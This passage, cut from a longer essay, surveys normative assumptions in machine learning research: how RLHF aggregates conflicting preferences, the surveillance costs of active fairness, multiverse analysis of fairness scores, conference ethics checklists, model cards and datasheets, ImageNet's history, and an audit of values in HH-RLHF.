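| Case 1: the 60% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1: the 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Case 1: average | 6.0 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Case 2: the 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: the 40% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
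| Case 2: average | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

B has the highest average utility in the first case, and A has the highest in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Except with some unusual distributions, the Borda count does give that ranking if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. Those conditions would poorly describe people who fall into opposing camps.

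Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to each of the 20% of users who need it and wastes the time of the other 80%, a loss of one unit each. Including it has an average benefit of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so RLHF would train the chatbot to omit it. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

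Shirali and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a mathematical argument for averaging people's scores. A person's choices reveal only the differences between their scores, so adding 5 to all of them has no observable effect. Suppose one person gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1, while another gives A 0 and B 1. A has the higher average, and still does if we add 5 to both of the second person's scores. But if we judge each answer by its lowest score, B wins before the change and A wins after it. Shirali and colleagues prove that only an affine combination, essentially a weighted average, always gives a ranking that is unaffected by such changes.

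This argument supports using an average, but not necessarily the Borda count or standard RLHF, and it doesn't show that an average treats people fairly. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that finding the average may require information that developers often lack, such as which annotator made each choice.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz and colleagues, 2025) examines how far RLHF can fall short of the highest achievable average utility. *Distortion* is that highest average divided by the average the trained model achieves, so a distortion of 2 means that users get half of what was possible. The following bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. Halpern and colleagues report that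 for large η, the worst-case distortion of the Borda count is at least about η. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee less than about η/2. These are worst cases, so RLHF may do much better in practice, but they show that another method can offer a stronger guarantee from the same data.

### Other ways to combine preferences

The table shows what several alternatives would choose for the person who asked about their job, and what each one takes for granted.

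| Method | Choice | Normative assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | Broad acceptability matters more than winning each majority vote |
| Condorcet-consistent rule | A | The majority should decide each pair, however weak its preference |
| Maximin | B in case 1, A in case 2 | The group that does worst has priority |
| Random dictatorship | A with 60% probability, B with 40% | Everyone deserves an equal chance to decide |
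| A separate model for each group | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | People should get the answers they prefer |

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and a *Condorcet-consistent* rule chooses that option whenever there is one. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that approximate such rules, including Copeland's. With these losses, developers could choose a voting rule openly instead of getting the Borda count by default.

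Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these figures, a reward model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. Dong and colleagues show that giving a reward model more detailed information about answers can expose more of these cycles. In tests on three datasets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

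A *maximal lottery* deals with cycles by choosing at random. Its probabilities are set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat it in a majority vote on average. In this example, each answer would have a one-third chance. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to language models by training a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any competing model. This method achieves the η/2 guarantee, but users may not want a chatbot's advice to depend on chance, and the method still doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

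Maximin would protect low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it needs a common scale for comparing one group's scores with another's. Developers must also decide what counts as a group. If they group students by age instead of income, the problem may not show up in the scores. A small group that strongly dislikes an answer could also keep it from everyone else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which a reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on reward models built from language models, using data from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. They also collected pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer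 higher than the safe one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using a very low score from the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging answers by the low end of their range of scores, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when it used the average score. This cautious rule assumes that strong disapproval from one point of view matters more than approval from others. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but the same rule would count against a poem that some readers love and others hate. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

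Developers can also train separate models for different groups or adapt one model to each user. This avoids some compromises, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow the information people encounter and reinforce their existing beliefs. These approaches also don't settle cases where one user's preferred answer could harm someone else.

Of these alternatives, Copeland's rule may be the most widely used, because developers end up with it whenever they keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues report that several recent training methods build on Nash learning. However, An and Du list as an open problem how to certify that a trained model follows its intended voting rule under realistic conditions. They also ask who should choose the rule.

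A developer who wants to protect minorities may have to change what they ask annotators as well as how training combines the answers. If each person compares only one pair of answers, a population that is indifferent between them looks the same as one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing views, because each answer wins half the comparisons in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population.

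## Stating normative assumptions and testing the effect of changing them

Cooper recommends that researchers write down the value judgments behind their proposals, then change those judgments and see whether the proposals still make sense. A chatbot developer who relies on the Borda count, a bank that equalises its error rates and a hospital that picks the most accurate model also make value judgments that they could write down.

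### The procedure

Combined with related work, Cooper's advice gives a procedure that a researcher could follow before publishing:

1. Write the paper's practical claim as a conclusion about what someone should do.
2. List the premises the conclusion needs.
3. Mark the premises that are wholly or partly normative.
4. Replace each marked premise with a rival that a reasonable person could hold.
5. Check whether the conclusion survives.

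The first two steps draw on Mothilal and colleagues, who treat an assumption as a premise that supports a target. They look for premises about what the target means, why an action is better than the alternatives, and why it would achieve the target. In Google's answer about choosing annotators for PaLM 2, they find two assumptions besides the belief that hiring without special effort would be inclusive. One is that the world already represents people equally, and the other is that doing nothing is better than deliberately raising some group's share.

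Cooper proposes the third step. Cooper and Abrams also recommend it, adding that reviewers could then examine normative assumptions as rigorously as mathematical ones.

The last two steps adapt an idea from the economist Edward Leamer, whom both papers quote. Leamer wrote that an inference is "not believable if it is fragile", meaning that minor changes in assumptions can reverse it. In a passage reproduced on the website Researchclopedia, he calls a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions tested is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. Leamer was writing about statistical choices, such as which variables to include, and Cooper proposes treating value judgments the same way.

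### Collecting more data about a disadvantaged group

The advice that Cooper criticises, to collect more features about a disadvantaged group, is a form of *active fairness*, which means collecting more information about the people or groups that are hardest for a model to classify. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as an alternative to a wasteful method. Suppose a bank predicts repayment well for one group and badly for another. The wasteful method equalises the error rates by ignoring what the bank knows about some people in the first group and deciding their cases at random. This makes the first group worse off and doesn't help the second.

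Noriega-Campero and colleagues compare their alternative to a hospital that orders more tests when a diagnosis is uncertain. In one version, the bank collects a fixed number of features about each member of a group. In another, it keeps collecting features about each applicant until the predicted probability is high or low enough for a decision, or until there are no more features to collect. On four real datasets, including one about poverty in Mexican households, they found that active methods could achieve substantially lower error rates than randomising, with the same average amount of information per person.

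Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give another reason to collect data. In healthcare and criminal justice, any increase in errors could be devastating, so they would rather fix gaps in the data than restrict the model.

Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes a group's cases easier to classify if and only if it contains information about the label that the existing features lack. In their numerical example, an exam separates good candidates from bad ones by 4 standard deviations in the advantaged group but only 3 in the disadvantaged group. If half of each group is good, the best cut-offs give error rates of 2.3% for the advantaged group and 6.7% for the disadvantaged group. Adding a second, independent test that separates good from bad candidates in the disadvantaged group by 1 standard deviation would lower that group's error rate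 to 5.7%.

The conclusion to examine is that a bank should collect extra features about the disadvantaged group.

| Premise | Kind | Rival premise | Effect of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features add information about who will repay | Factual | They repeat what the bank already knows | The conclusion fails |
| Answering more questions does applicants no harm | Mixed | It adds to the surveillance of people already watched closely | Depends on how bad the surveillance is |
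| The bank may question one group more than another | Normative | Everyone should answer the same questions | The bank can still collect the features, but from everyone |
| Applicants who agree to answer have no complaint | Normative | People who badly need a loan can't freely refuse | The case is weaker in lending than in medicine |

Cooper and Abrams reject the second and third premises. They point to the long history of surveillance in the United States of Black activists, Japanese Americans during the Second World War, Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and transgender people. They argue that active fairness adds to the burden of surveillance on marginalized groups and leaves privileged groups even less surveilled by comparison.

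They also think attempts to include the cost have not gone far enough. Noriega-Campero and colleagues mention privacy costs, but their tests treat every feature as equally costly. Later work led by Michiel Bakker gives features different costs but assumes that each feature has the same cost for everyone. That assumption fails for a question about gender identity, because transgender people may face discrimination for answering it.

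Dutta and colleagues reply that surveilling a whole population without consent differs from questioning people who have applied for something. Job applicants usually want an interview, because it lets them show strengths that a CV doesn't, and patients in pain want more tests. This argument is convincing when people would ask for the extra attention, but less so when a bank demands more documents from people who can't borrow anywhere else.

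They also point out that an institution can collect the extra features from everyone. This removes the unequal burden but may leave a larger gap than collecting them only from the disadvantaged group. In the exam example, the groups' error rates differ by 4.4 percentage points. Giving the second test only to the disadvantaged group reduces the gap to 3.4 points. Giving it to everyone reduces the gap only to 3.7 points, assuming the test is equally informative for both groups, because the advantaged group's error rate falls too. Someone who insists on equal treatment can still support collecting more data, but must accept a slightly wider gap and more questions overall.

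### Varying the cost of surveillance

The second premise is harder to test because surveillance could be a minor nuisance or a serious harm. Cooper suggests asking how much surveillance is tolerable for a given gain in fairness. The following example uses invented figures to show how the answer can change a recommendation.

Suppose three extra features would reduce an error gap by 4, 2 and 1 percentage points. We can measure the burden of collecting a feature by the size of the gap that would be equally bad. With a burden of 3, for example, collecting one feature is as bad as leaving a 3-point gap in place. The table shows the reduction in the gap minus the total burden as features are added, starting with the most useful.

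| Cost per feature | Collect one | Collect two | Collect three | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −4 | −8 | 0 |

A researcher who never mentions surveillance has in effect used the first row. If reasonable people put the cost anywhere from 0 to 5, the advice to collect all three features is fragile by Leamer's standard, since it holds only for costs below 1. The advice to collect the first feature is much less fragile, because it holds for any cost below 4. This fits Cooper's suggestion that a small set of high-quality features might be acceptable even if indiscriminate collection is not.

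Averaging the harm from collecting a feature can also obscure disagreement among applicants. If each feature does 1 point of harm to 90% of applicants and 6 points to the other 10%, the average is 1.5, and collecting two features is best according to the table. But for the 10%, collecting even the first feature does more harm than good.

### Stating values as axioms

People who think that questioning one group more closely violates its members' rights would refuse to weigh this harm against the error gap, because in their view no reduction in the gap would make up for it. A researcher can represent this view as a condition that a decision either meets or breaks.

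*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) offers a general way to write such conditions. It describes a decision as the available information x, a rule f, and the outcome y = f(x). An *axiom* divides all possible decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it. Unlike a worldview axiom, which describes how data relate to people's real qualities, this kind of axiom defines which decisions are acceptable.

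Abramowitz and Mattei classify axioms by which parts of a decision they depend on. The table applies four of these types to a bank's loan decisions, where x is all the applicants' files and y is the list of loans.

| Type | Example | What an outsider must see to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Every applicant must have answered the same questions | The files |
| Procedural | Changing the race recorded in a file must never change the result | The rule |
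| Consequentialist | The bank must make at least 100 loans | The loans |
| Blackbox | Approval rates must be equal across groups | The files and the loans |

This classification helps researchers avoid claiming more than they have tested. A bank can show that its approval rates were equal last year by publishing the figures, but to show that its rule always gives equal rates, it would have to show what the rule does with every possible set of applicants. Similarly, a benchmark result supports a claim about the cases tested much better than a claim about all possible cases.

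The same distinction can make an explanation misleading. Suppose a bank decides on loans by interview in quiet years and by credit score in busy ones. An applicant in a quiet year believes that banks should always decide by interview, and the bank tells them that it did. This gives a false impression, because the bank would have used a credit score if more people had applied. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception.

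Stating people's demands as formal axioms can also show that they are incompatible. For example, an imperfect model can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups that repay at different rates. But Abramowitz and Mattei don't judge which axioms are good, and they leave open how to find out people's positions and translate ordinary statements into axioms. An axiom also can't express degrees of harm unless someone sets a limit, such as one extra question per applicant, and choosing that limit is much like choosing a cost for the harm.

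### Multiverse analysis

Changing one premise at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together. *Multiverse analysis* avoids this by rerunning a study under every combination of the defensible choices on a list. Psychologists introduced it after many published findings in their field failed to replicate.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied multiverse analysis to fairness. Their models used American census data to predict whether people with low incomes had public health insurance. The researchers varied nine design choices, such as whether the model could use race and how to group ages, which gave 61,440 combinations. They measured unfairness by the largest difference between racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Across the combinations, this score ranged from 0 (equal rates) to 1, the highest possible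 value. It was only weakly related to accuracy, so many similarly accurate models differed greatly in fairness.

The choice that mattered most was how to divide the data into training and test sets, which few people would call a normative decision. Developers can divide the data at random, or they can make sure that both sets contain the same share of insured people or of each racial group. This choice explained 37.5% of the variation in the fairness score, and its interaction with the cut-off for classifying someone as uninsured explained another 31.3%. Treating only the 10% of people with the lowest scores as uninsured gave the least fair results when developers balanced the sets by insurance status alone, but the fairest on average with any other way of dividing the data. A researcher who varied only the cut-off could therefore have found this 10% cut-off to be the least fair or the fairest,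 depending on how they had divided the data.

Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways, varying which racial groups they compared, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they tested. For 94.51% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the main evaluation but a perfect 0 under another. A developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing how to test it, a practice Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

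Very small groups probably explain part of this spread. The smallest of the nine racial categories in the data contains about 0.01% of the people. A model can easily be wrong about all or none of a handful of people, so including them can push the score towards 1. But leaving them out would hide how the model performs on them, so the developer still has to decide how much weight to give a group with so little data.

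Simson and colleagues studied only one prediction task, and they make no general claim about which choices matter most. It is also hard to say which choices count as defensible. Their list includes dropping minority groups because other researchers do it, although they consider it highly questionable. A multiverse analysis can vary only the choices that change the calculation. It can't test whether collecting the data was acceptable, because every score would be the same either way.

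### Objections to the procedure

A list of assumptions may have no end because, as Mothilal and colleagues note, a premise of one argument can be the conclusion of another, which has premises of its own. Cooper accepts that researchers may not manage a complete list. A partial list is still useful, because if replacing one assumption with a plausible alternative reverses a recommendation, that is enough to show that the recommendation is fragile. Testing only the listed assumptions can't prove that a recommendation is robust, since the list may omit one that matters.

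Researchers can also concentrate on the choices that make the most difference. In the multiverse study, how the data was divided, the cut-off and the interaction between them explained about 77% of the variation in fairness. Simson and colleagues could identify the most important choices from a random 1% of the combinations, so the method can be used with much less computation. It ranks only the choices that someone thought to include.

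A second objection is that setting the cost figure requires a new value judgment. Someone had to decide how many points of error a loss of privacy is worth, even though a cost of 3 looks like a measurement. Cooper and Abrams acknowledge a similar problem with one of their suggestions, a statistical correction for past discrimination, which would bring its own normative assumptions. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting the cost at which the recommendation changes instead of choosing a figure. If readers know that the second feature is worth collecting only at costs below 2, they can apply their own judgment. This still assumes that privacy and fairness can be traded against each other, so researchers should also report what follows if some kinds of questioning are ruled out entirely.

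The most serious difficulty is that authors may not notice their own assumptions. Mothilal and colleagues expected this, so in their interviews they also asked participants to analyse extracts from other developers' documents. Many readily noticed assumptions in the PaLM 2 answer about annotators. But technical practitioners often stopped asking questions once they reached a number, such as "40% higher". Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers get help from social scientists and consider how their backgrounds influence their assumptions.

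Even researchers who see their premises can choose rival premises that favor their conclusion. In the invented example, researchers who never consider a cost above 0.9 will find that collecting all three features is always best. Economists raised a similar complaint about Leamer's *extreme bounds analysis*, which reports the highest and lowest estimates that different sets of variables produce. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argues that the method is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was designed to replace. It would therefore be better if someone who opposes the recommendation chose at least some of the rival premises.

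### Evidence that the procedure changes research

Cooper, writing alone and with Abrams, supports the proposal by criticising published papers, and does not report a trial in which researchers used it. Mothilal and colleagues leave evaluating their framework to future work. Simson and colleagues show that fairness scores depend heavily on developers' choices, but do not study whether developers who learn this build different systems.

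The history of Leamer's own proposal is not encouraging. His 1983 paper "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics" attracted attention, but in *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, published by BITSS, a group that promotes transparent social science, he recalls that "no one pursued my interest in these sensitivity results". The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later argued that Leamer had diagnosed the problem correctly but had not necessarily found the right solution, according to The Incidental Economist's blog post *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*.

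Many economists responded to the problem by designing studies around natural experiments, in which something outside the researcher's control, such as a change in the law, affects some people and not others. These studies can rely less on disputed choices about which variables to include. A bank could likewise make its extra questions optional, to rely less on its own estimate of how much answering burdens each applicant. It would still have to decide how to treat the people who decline.

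## Disclosure rules, dataset histories and outside participants

Researchers who list their own premises can miss the ones that everyone around them shares, but other people can help find them. Conferences can require authors to write about the effects of their work, historians can find out why a team built a dataset as it did, and the people a system affects can object to its purpose.

### What conferences require

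For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, both good and bad. It also let reviewers flag papers for ethical review by a separate team. A year later it replaced the statement with its checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it.

The leading conferences now have different rules. NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist, ICML requires an impact statement, and ICLR only encourages an ethics statement.

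| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must write | Answers to a checklist, including one about positive and negative impacts | An impact statement | No ethics statement |
| Least they can do | Answer that the impact question does not apply, and say why | Copy two sentences that ICML supplies | Leave it out |
| Whether a discussion of impact uses up the page limit | Yes, in the main text | No | No, up to one page |

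ICML provides two sentences that authors can use if their work has only the well-known effects of advancing machine learning. Authors who use them state that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML's ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but its program chairs can in extreme cases. ICLR's newest instructions require authors to describe their use of AI but still only recommend an ethics statement.

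Authors can reasonably answer the NeurIPS impact question without mentioning the value judgment behind their measure of success. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, a 2026 paper on how much randomness to use when a language model writes answers, states that the question does not apply because the work is foundational and releases no new model or data. The paper measures success by pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being right, pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This score is useful to a programmer who can easily test ten answers, but misleading for a patient who will act on the first.

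### Research ethics and the effects of research

This gap exists partly because "ethics" covers several responsibilities. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) divides them into three categories. The table applies these categories to the hospital's program for detecting disease.

| Category | Question about the hospital's program |
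|---|---|
| Research integrity | Did the developers report its errors honestly? |
| Harm from the research process | Did patients agree to the use of their scans? |
| Downstream consequences | Will doctors miss more sick patients once they rely on it? |

A study can do well in one category and badly in another. For example, researchers might carefully protect their volunteers' privacy while developing a tool that invades other people's privacy.

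Normative assumptions fall into more than one category. Ashurst and colleagues put the assumption that a metric reflects the researchers' true goals under research integrity, and the choice of research question under downstream consequences. An author who counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad could therefore disclose this as a limitation of the score. NeurIPS already tells authors to state important assumptions alongside their contributions. It could ask more specifically which errors the main score weights equally.

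Ashurst et al. think authors' responsibility for downstream consequences may depend on how close the work is to practical use and how new its applications are. They also warn against making researchers make up for a lack of laws on finished systems.

### What authors wrote

The 2020 requirement made authors write about harm, which hardly any of the older papers studied by Birhane and colleagues had mentioned. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed the themes in a sample of the statements. They covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce harm, but they varied in how specific they were and how they dealt with uncertainty. A statement such as "This could harm privacy" gives readers much less to examine than "a landlord could use this to identify tenants'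 visitors".

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all NeurIPS 2020 papers and found that authors differed in how much they engaged with the task and how willing they were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They recommended better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Neither study could show whether writing a statement changed anyone's research, because authors wrote the statements for papers they had already finished.

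Critics say that checklists encourage box-ticking. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field seldom wrote ethics statements, and that those who did often failed to engage with the implications of their work. It argues that the NeurIPS checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy and doesn't reach a paper's readers.

Stronger evidence comes from EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, which published the checklists of its accepted 2025 papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed almost 74,000 answers from 3,214 papers. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. When main-track authors answered "no" to a question in a section that applied to them, about 45% gave no reason or one of ten words or fewer. Of the 1,809 main-track checklists, 281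 contained a contradiction. For example, some authors said that they had neither used nor created any datasets or similar materials, but also that they had documented them.

Word counts are a crude measure of effort, because a short answer such as "we release no data" may be complete. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. A "yes" isn't always reliable, since some authors who said they had discussed risks referred readers to a section that covered only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Authors who know this have a reason to answer "yes" whenever they can.

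### Whether ethics reviews change the research

Reviewers can challenge a weak answer, but authors may respond by changing only their wording. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares the original and later versions of 446 papers that reviewers at ICLR had flagged on ethical grounds. All the papers had been rejected or withdrawn before their authors released the new versions.

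| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

Changes in the last group included removing details that identified people, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

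The 17% figure may understate the effect of ethics reviews, because the study could not count projects that authors abandoned after a flag. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the review, which would make the figure too high. The figure also doesn't show how many papers needed to change, because reviewers can be mistaken. In six of the 25 cases, the authors had already been following the practice in question.

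Nishi et al. recommend an ethics review before researchers collect data or run experiments, when changes are easier to make. They also want authors who resubmit a paper to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags. This would make it harder to avoid an ethics concern by finding new reviewers.

### Papers that argue for a position

Conferences also accept papers that argue openly about what the field should do. In ICML's position paper track, authors must state their position in the title and respond to at least one credible opposing view. They don't have to write an impact statement, since the paper itself should explain the impact.

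Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, used a language model to classify 191 submissions. The model labelled 143 (75%) "reformist", meaning they proposed improving an existing practice, and 33 (17%) "normative", meaning they proposed a new direction. Both kinds are normative in the wider sense that they make claims about what researchers ought to do, such as "we should evaluate models differently". By that standard, at least 92% of the submissions argued for a normative conclusion.

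The exact split is uncertain. A human annotator agreed with the model on 81% of the papers, but labelling every paper "reformist" would have matched the model on 75%. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly the same average rating, 6.24 and 6.29 out of 10, so there is no sign that they penalised proposals for new directions.

Only one of the 191 papers explicitly stated what evidence would undermine its position. Yang and colleagues recommend that every position paper include such a statement. This would be easy to write for a claim that a benchmark contains wrong answers. For a claim that researchers owe more to patients than to hospitals, an author might instead name an argument or example that would change their mind.

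These tracks show that reviewers can assess arguments about values. But a researcher who submits an ordinary paper to the main track can still treat higher accuracy as progress without answering anyone who disagrees.

### Model cards and datasheets

A *datasheet* documents a dataset, and a *model card* documents a trained model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. For both, developers answer a standard set of questions for people who may use their work. NeurIPS recommends such templates.

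Many disclosure questions are factual, such as who paid for a dataset and whether the people in it gave consent. The answers can reveal grounds for a moral objection even if the developers express no moral view. For example, a hospital that learns patients never agreed to the use of their scans can decide for itself whether to use the dataset.

Developers reveal more about their values when they have to give reasons for their choices. The model card template includes questions about why developers chose their performance measure and decision threshold. One developer might write, "We flag patients whose risk is above 10% because we consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm." Another might write, "We used the default of 50%." The second developer gives no moral reason, but the hospital can see from the answer that nobody may have considered how bad each kind of mistake is.

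Developers can also give an answer that is too short to help, as Google did when it answered "No" about the choice of annotators for PaLM 2, or skip the harder sections. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

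### The history of a dataset

Documentation depends on what developers remember and are willing to disclose. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, propose that researchers also study the histories of benchmark datasets. They call this a *genealogy*, after the philosopher Michel Foucault's method of tracing how practices and ideas formed and changed. They ask four questions:

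- How do the creators of datasets describe and justify their decisions?
- What circumstances led people to create a particular dataset?
- How did it become an authority, and how did that affect research?
- What habits and rules do people follow when they collect and label data today?

To answer these questions, they suggest reading the published papers, interviewing creators and labellers, analysing citations and observing laboratories. They expect this to uncover decisions that researchers stop noticing once a dataset is in common use. Their paper sets out a research programme and does not follow one dataset from start to finish. The history of ImageNet shows what researchers can find with this method.

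ImageNet's creators took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. They collected pictures through web searches, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture matched its category. This assumes that a photograph can show whether a word applies, which is reasonable for "teapot", but WordNet also contains many words for kinds of people. In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew attention to photographs of people in categories such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac". Nobody can tell from a photograph that someone has a compulsion to steal. The workers could reject a picture that didn't fit its category, but they weren't asked to decide whether the category should exist.

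That year, ImageNet's creators reported that they had judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people unsafe. They proposed removing those categories, along with about 600,000 images. Public criticism and the creators' own review led to a change in the dataset.

This change hardly affected the ImageNet contest, which used only 1,000 categories, three of them kinds of people. About 120 were breeds of dog, many of which the organisers had added in 2012 to test whether models could make fine distinctions. Since each category had the same number of test images, about 12% of a model's score depended on pictures of dog breeds. This was a sensible test, but it was also a decision about what was worth recognising. A researcher who cites an ImageNet score as evidence of progress in vision relies on that decision, usually without mentioning it.

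Writing a dataset's history takes a lot of work, and the evidence may no longer exist. Denton et al. note that people often leave no record of the negotiations and assumptions behind a dataset, which is why they also want to observe people as they build one.

### Auditing the values in preference data

Auditors can cover far more data than historians can, but they need suitable categories. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which human values appear in chatbot training datasets. They searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for papers on human values and grouped what they found into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

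The most common categories in this sample were seeking information for practical use (37%) and seeking knowledge for its own sake (31%). Justice and rights was the least common, at 3%. Obi and colleagues used the labels to train a classifier, which they applied to all of HH-RLHF and to two other datasets. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84% correct.

| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen answers | HH-RLHF, rejected answers | OpenAI WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
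|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets represent justice and wellbeing poorly, and worry about using models trained on them in fields such as medicine and law enforcement. The shares suggest that the datasets contain few conversations about justice. The 0.04% in WebGPT is about eight examples, so a chatbot trained on it would have little chance to learn to handle such questions. However, the classifier makes so many mistakes that the true number could be quite different.

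A larger problem is that the chosen and rejected answers, shown in the first two columns, have almost identical shares of each category. A reward model learns from the differences between these answers, but the labels seem to describe the topic of a conversation more than what annotators preferred. For example, if a user asks how to buy a slave, and one answer refuses while the other helps, both conversations could count as being about justice. The shares would be the same whether annotators chose the refusal or the help, although the two choices would train very different chatbots.

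The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each conversation. The chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last reply, so in a long conversation the classifier may not have reached the part that differed. A better audit would compare the two replies directly and record what the chosen one did better.

Reading individual examples revealed more. In one, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and annotators chose the answer that suggested changing the definition of "woman". Developers can remove or relabel such an example without agreeing on a complete list of human values.

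### Researchers who question their own assumptions

A *standpoint statement*, also called a positionality statement, describes the authors' backgrounds and how these may have influenced their work. Obi and colleagues give some of this information about their annotators, whose nationalities included Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani, and whose expertise covered ethics, computing and human–computer interaction. Readers learn something about who chose the labels, but not how other people would have labelled the same conversations. The annotators agreed closely in a test, but only after several rounds of discussion about how to use the categories.

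A standpoint statement is more useful when it connects the authors' experience to a particular decision. For example, the developers of a loan model might write, "No bank has ever refused any of us a loan, and we treated a refusal as harmless to the applicant." A reader could then question that assumption. But authors often don't know how their background has influenced them, and some have good reasons to keep details such as a disability private.

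The computer scientist Philip Agre described a more demanding form of self-examination in a 1997 essay, *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*. As a doctoral student at MIT in the 1980s, he learned to treat action as making a plan and then carrying it out. He began to doubt this after reading philosophy and sociology and closely observing everyday routines, in which people seemed to improvise much of what they did. He and David Chapman then wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to its current situation instead of making a plan.

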